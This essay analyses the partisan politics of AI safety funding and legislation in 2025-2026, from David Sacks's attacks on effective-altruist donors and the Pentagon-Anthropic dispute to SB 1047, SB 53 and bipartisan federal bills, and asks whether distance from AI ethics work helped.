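In November Sacks attacked the funders of AI safety work, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She named Open Philanthropy, soon to become Coefficient Giving, as by far the largest source.

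Sacks argued that the donors' money had worked, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, also noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction, the donors' main concern.

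Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum recognized the risks. It had some evidence for this, since its staff had looked for conservative grantees and Good Ventures had just loosened its limits on right-of-center grants. Neither fact seems to have swayed Sacks.

Weiss-Blatt's list allows a rough comparison between two donors. Tallinn's money had gone through a fund that openly invited fairness proposals in 2024 and 2025, while Moskovitz's foundation had paid for hardly any research on bias. If fairness grants were the main reason for conservatives' anger, Tallinn should have been the likelier target, but the attack centered on Moskovitz. His larger spending and his donations to Democrats easily explain that, and a comparison of two donors can't prove much. Still, avoiding bias research didn't protect Moskovitz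 from the attack.

### Humans First

Safety advocates also tried to reach conservatives directly. In 2025 Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's program *War Room*, discussed a popular movement with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Zhang and a colleague registered the organization that became Humans First in January 2026, and the center gave it a loan.

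Humans First started with a left wing led by Alex McCoy and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, who had founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally before the January 6 riot. In March about 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, met in a New York church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that during the meeting, Sacks shared an essay about the group and called it "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views.

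Jordan Schachtel objected mainly to the group's funding, which he said came from Bay Area progressives. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he added that effective altruists who want to regulate speech have learned to "call it safety". Of all the attacks, this is closest to the fear that AI safety will inherit a bad reputation from AI ethics. But Schachtel was talking about limits on what chatbots may say, which don't depend on found

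 grants.

Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. So it tried to distance itself from its donors' movement rather than from AI ethics.

In April, Humans First became an openly conservative group with Kremer as chair, and its left wing began to organize separately. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the two sides use different language and work in different ways. She told Transformer that members need to trust their leaders, which is difficult when those leaders disagree about Trump. The split is fairly good evidence that a formal alliance with the left makes it harder to organize conservatives. However, McCoy's wing came from climate and progressive campaigns, not from research on bias.

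The change didn't satisfy the group's critics, and Transformer found that it may have made them angrier. In June a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center complained that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, had already accused the wider movement of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats kept control. Even a safety funder that hires conservatives and drops every progressive cause can't easily hide where its money comes from. Kremer said Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, but the Center for AI Safety, which made the loan, had received more than $10.5 million from his main grantmaker by early 2024.

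Humans First did gain some influence. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Trump later signed a pared-back order on AI oversight, and Kremer claimed it as a victory, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Humans First might have found it harder to collect those signatures if McCoy's environmentalists had still been in the group.

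Bannon himself doesn't seem to need much distance from the left. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment news site, lists him as a signatory of a joint statement on AI, along with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, one of the best-known AI ethics organizations. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped organize the meeting behind the statement.

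Sacks and Bannon belong to different parts of the Republican coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a quarrel between technology investors, such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and populists, such as Bannon and Tucker Carlson. The investors oppose most AI rules and have business reasons to do so. The populists already distrust technology companies. Distance from ethics work could therefore matter much only to Republicans in neither group, who write fewer posts about it.

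### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The word "woke" had its most serious consequences in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic let the military use its AI model, Claude, for most purposes but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without human involvement. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 speech, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, promised that his department's AI "will not be woke" and contrasted it with "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge" (Fortune, 2026).

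WYSU's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reports that Hegseth and other officials called Anthropic's two limits "woke AI." AI experts cited in the story, by NPR's Bobby Allyn, say the term is ill-defined and that officials seem to use it both for any safety protection and for the belief that chatbots lean left.

On February 27, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism" and declared it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He had been calmer in private three days earlier, when he told the company that its concerns were "understandable", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on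 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 4, after Hegseth had formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries still emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

In August the judge in that case, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. A month later another court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The courts disagreed about retaliation, but both conflicts began with Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude. The "hidden biases" mentioned in the department's four-page justification refer to the risk that Anthropic might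 tamper with the model, not that the model might favor a race or gender.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the Pentagon simply disliked Anthropic's "general political vibe", according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That could include a reputation for progressive views about bias. Ball's remark is the best support in this dispute for the idea that loose associations matter, though he didn't mention fairness.

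Anthropic is a company, so its case is weak evidence of how Congress would treat a foundation. It sells to the military, competes with firms that accepted the department's terms, and has a chief executive who argues with the government in newspapers. No safety funder is in that position. Still, the case shows that officials will call an organization woke over limits on weapons and surveillance. The case also affects funders indirectly, because Hegseth blamed effective altruism and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

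Anthropic had also done fairness research. In 2023 its researchers published a study of discrimination by race, gender and age in language models' decisions about people. Critics could have cited the study as evidence that the company was woke, but neither Trump nor Hegseth did so in his post, and it isn't among Sacks's reported complaints.

### What the critics objected to

| Attack | Main complaints | Closest thing to work on bias |
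|---|---|---|
| Sacks on Anthropic, October 2025 | State regulation, fear-mongering, support from a Democratic donor | "Woke AI", apparently including a safety law |
| Krishnan on safety groups, October 2025 | Alliance with the left, laws made in California | None reported |
| Sacks on donors, November 2025 | Effective-altruist billionaires, propaganda about AI | None reported |
| Trump and Hegseth on Anthropic, February 2026 | Limits on military use, effective altruism | "Woke" and "virtue-signaling" |
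| Sacks on Anthropic, March 2026 | Jobs for former Biden officials | None reported |
| Schachtel on Humans First, March 2026 | Progressive donors, regulation | Claim that "safety" hides limits on speech |
| Bull Moose Project, May 2026 | Democratic donors, staff and policies | None reported |

Nobody in the table complained about a grant for fairness research. Three of the seven used words that could refer to such research, but they were describing a safety law, a contract and limits on chatbots. Avoiding fairness research could not have prevented complaints about regulation or donors.

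These are only the few attacks that reporters chose to quote, and Sacks alone posted many more. They also can't show what critics would have written if the donors had funded AI ethics work. If Coefficient had spent $50 million on racial bias in lending software, Sacks would probably have mentioned it in November 2025, and some Republican legislators might have found that more persuasive than his complaint about billionaires. By keeping their distance, the donors may have denied him a useful example without protecting themselves from attack.

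### Ties to the Biden administration

Sacks made another complaint in a March 1, 2026 post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. He endorsed Andreessen's 2024 claim that Biden officials wanted to limit AI to two or three large companies under government control, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The site also attacked more than $3 million in Biden-era grants to counter misinformation and "hate", but it blamed the State Department for them, not safety philanthropies.

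The safety field's work with the Biden administration is a strong rival explanation for its partisan reputation. In a 2025 online discussion among safety advocates, one participant argued that the field had offered technical proposals to whoever was in power, which happened to be Biden. In this participant's view, Republicans had no strong opinion of these ideas until his administration adopted some of them, and its adoption was enough to turn them against the ideas. On this account, the field would have been seen as Democratic even if nobody had studied bias.

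Others in the discussion thought the damage was shallow. One believed that Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported. An advocate who had lobbied Congress said that Republican staff in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. He had advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. An executive order can't meet that standard, since the president signs it alone.

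If Republicans objected to fairness, they should have attacked measures that mention discrimination and left pure safety measures alone. If they objected to Biden, they should have disliked anything his officials had favored, then relaxed once Republicans proposed similar ideas. Sacks's attack on SB 53 fits the second pattern better, and so does the letter from Trump's allies asking the government to check models before release, an idea close to the safety tests in Biden's order. The evidence is inconclusive because Biden's order covered both fairness and safety, so someone who disliked one could easily have come to dislike the other.

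A funder worried about this would pay more attention to which officials its grantees advise, where its former fellows work and whether a Republican has agreed to sponsor a bill. Refusing to fund a study of hiring software would not help with any of these.

### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote an AI safety bill that failed in 2024 and another that passed in 2025. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each chamber in both years, so neither bill needed Republican votes.

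SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Zvi, in *AI #138 Part 2*, recalls that the industry fiercely fought the prospect of liability, although it applied only to damage of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. Later the Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump, supported it, so the two probably weren't following party lines.

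Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Ethics researchers often make the same objection to safety policy. If that was Newsom's real reason, the bill's narrow focus on catastrophe cost it some support on the left. But technology companies were also putting heavy pressure on him, and he may have found it more comfortable to cite the bill's narrowness than their opposition.

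Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it drops the liability rules that companies had fought. An expert panel he appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency. Nolan describes Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory to support the bill. By contrast, Zvi reports that Newsom vetoed a strong child-safety bill in the same season after industry lobbying. Even a cause with wide appeal could therefore fail if companies disliked the details.

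The two bills were equally distant from AI ethics. Neither had a section on bias, and the official sponsors of both (the outside groups that work with a bill's author) included Encode and Economic Security California, an economic-justice group. Encode's founder, who feared racial bias, started it in 2020 as a student campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software. The Center for AI Safety's political arm joined these two groups as a sponsor in 2024, and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, joined them in 2025.

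People with backgrounds in ethics and in safety worked together on a bill that failed in 2024 and on one that passed in 2025, so their alliance can't explain the failure. The changes in liability and in company support are much better explanations.

### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1, with support from both parties, to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The moratorium was one of the AI industry's main goals. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed removing it after a compromise with her colleague Ted Cruz failed, and Thom Tillis, another Republican, cast the only vote against removal.

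Ethics and safety groups were on the same side because the moratorium would have blocked laws on discrimination as well as laws on catastrophic risk. Anthropic and the consumer group Public Citizen both opposed it. Public Citizen later joined nurses and others in a coalition that the AI Now Institute publicized, and a Public Citizen representative cited the vote as a demand for "rules and accountability". If ethics groups' opposition were enough to make Republicans support the moratorium, we would expect more of them to have voted for it.

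But Republicans had their own reasons to vote this way. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the loss of state power, and Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to protect Tennessee musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The groups also seem to have campaigned alongside each other more than as one organization. The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost.

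Rejecting a ban on state laws is also easier than agreeing on a national law. A senator who wanted rules on deepfakes and a senator who wanted rules on biological weapons could both vote against the ban without settling who would enforce either set of rules. Supporters of a ban soon tried again, and Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* found Republicans openly split over it. Congress left the ban out of the annual defense bill in December 2025, and Trump then signed his order against state laws.

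### Bills with a sponsor from each party

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit to Department of Energy tests before release, and would fine those who refuse. The tests would cover several risks, including loss of control. The bill goes further than SB 53, and its Republican sponsor is one of the most conservative members of the Senate.

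Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together before. In September 2023 they published a framework for AI laws that would have required licenses for advanced models and made companies liable when their systems violate civil rights. Hawley had therefore endorsed a plan that combined safety with protection from discrimination. Two years later he introduced a bill limited to advanced systems, but by then he and Blumenthal had also introduced separate bills on other AI harms, so the narrower scope doesn't mean he regretted the combination.

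Politicians even further apart supported the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best AI chips to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, both backed it. The Senate passed it within its version of the defense bill in October 2025, as Zvi notes, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. Banks worked with Warren on competition with China even though she is known for her long work on discrimination in lending.

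In 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act in the House. One participant in an online debate that year called it a safety bill that nearly every faction, from Democrats to Trump's supporters, could accept, but this was a hopeful outsider's opinion and is weak evidence of how Congress would vote. Obernolte is another Republican with some tolerance for ethics topics, since the House AI task force he led with a Democrat in 2024 included a chapter on civil rights in its report.

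| Measure | Sponsors | Party division | Outcome | Ethics and safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener (D) | Passed by a Democratic legislature; Democrats divided | Vetoed | Worked together |
| SB 53, 2025 | Wiener (D) | Passed by a Democratic legislature | Became law | Worked together |
| Removal of the moratorium, 2025 | Blackburn (R) | 99–1 | Moratorium removed | On the same side, mostly in separate campaigns |
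| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | One sponsor from each party | Not known to have become law | No joint campaign known |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | One sponsor from each party | Not known to have become law | No joint campaign known |

The two federal safety bills have a Republican sponsor and focus on advanced AI, as advocates of distance recommend. Neither is known to have passed, whereas ethics and safety groups took the same side on both measures that succeeded. This does not show that alliances work better, because a bill needs far less agreement to pass in California's legislature than in Congress, where most bills fail regardless of who supports them.

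### Why the votes don't identify a cause

Safety funders kept away from bias research throughout this period, so their distance can't explain why one measure did better than another. Testing the effect of distance would require comparing similar bills, some whose supporters had kept away from bias research and some whose supporters hadn't. These five measures don't allow that comparison. They are a liability law, a disclosure law, a vote to remove a ban and two federal bills, and they went before different legislators in different years.

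AI also changed a good deal in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites reports that the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it, although Trump had told agencies to drop the company's products less than two months before. Amodei and senior White House officials had a friendly meeting about Mythos that month. Mythos did more to change the administration's behavior than Amodei's statement about hiring Republicans had.

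By the summer, according to Transformer, Krishnan had left the White House, Sacks had moved to a lesser advisory role, and the administration had started to restrict the export of models it considered dangerous. A Republican who opposed safety rules in 2025 and supported them in 2026 might have been reacting to Mythos, to constituents angry about data centers or to a new signal from the president. Safety donors' choice of grants is a much less likely reason.

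In the same 2026 debate, one participant predicted that AI safety would become partisan by 2028 whatever its advocates did, because American parties eventually divide over any issue that enough voters care about. Another blamed advocates for having sided with Democrats. Both could cite the same votes, because either explanation would lead us to expect sponsors from both parties early on.

Votes in state legislatures could provide better evidence. When a safety bill comes to the floor, a member sometimes proposes an amendment on bias. If it passes, researchers could compare Republicans' committee votes on the bill without the amendment with those same members' votes on the final version. A drop of ten or more Republican votes across several states, with no similar drop for bills that gained an unrelated amendment, would be evidence that joining the subjects reduces Republican support. Members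 who propose amendments may be trying to kill the bill, so researchers would have to separate hostile amendments from friendly ones. They would still be measuring the effect of a joint bill, not of a donor's other grants.
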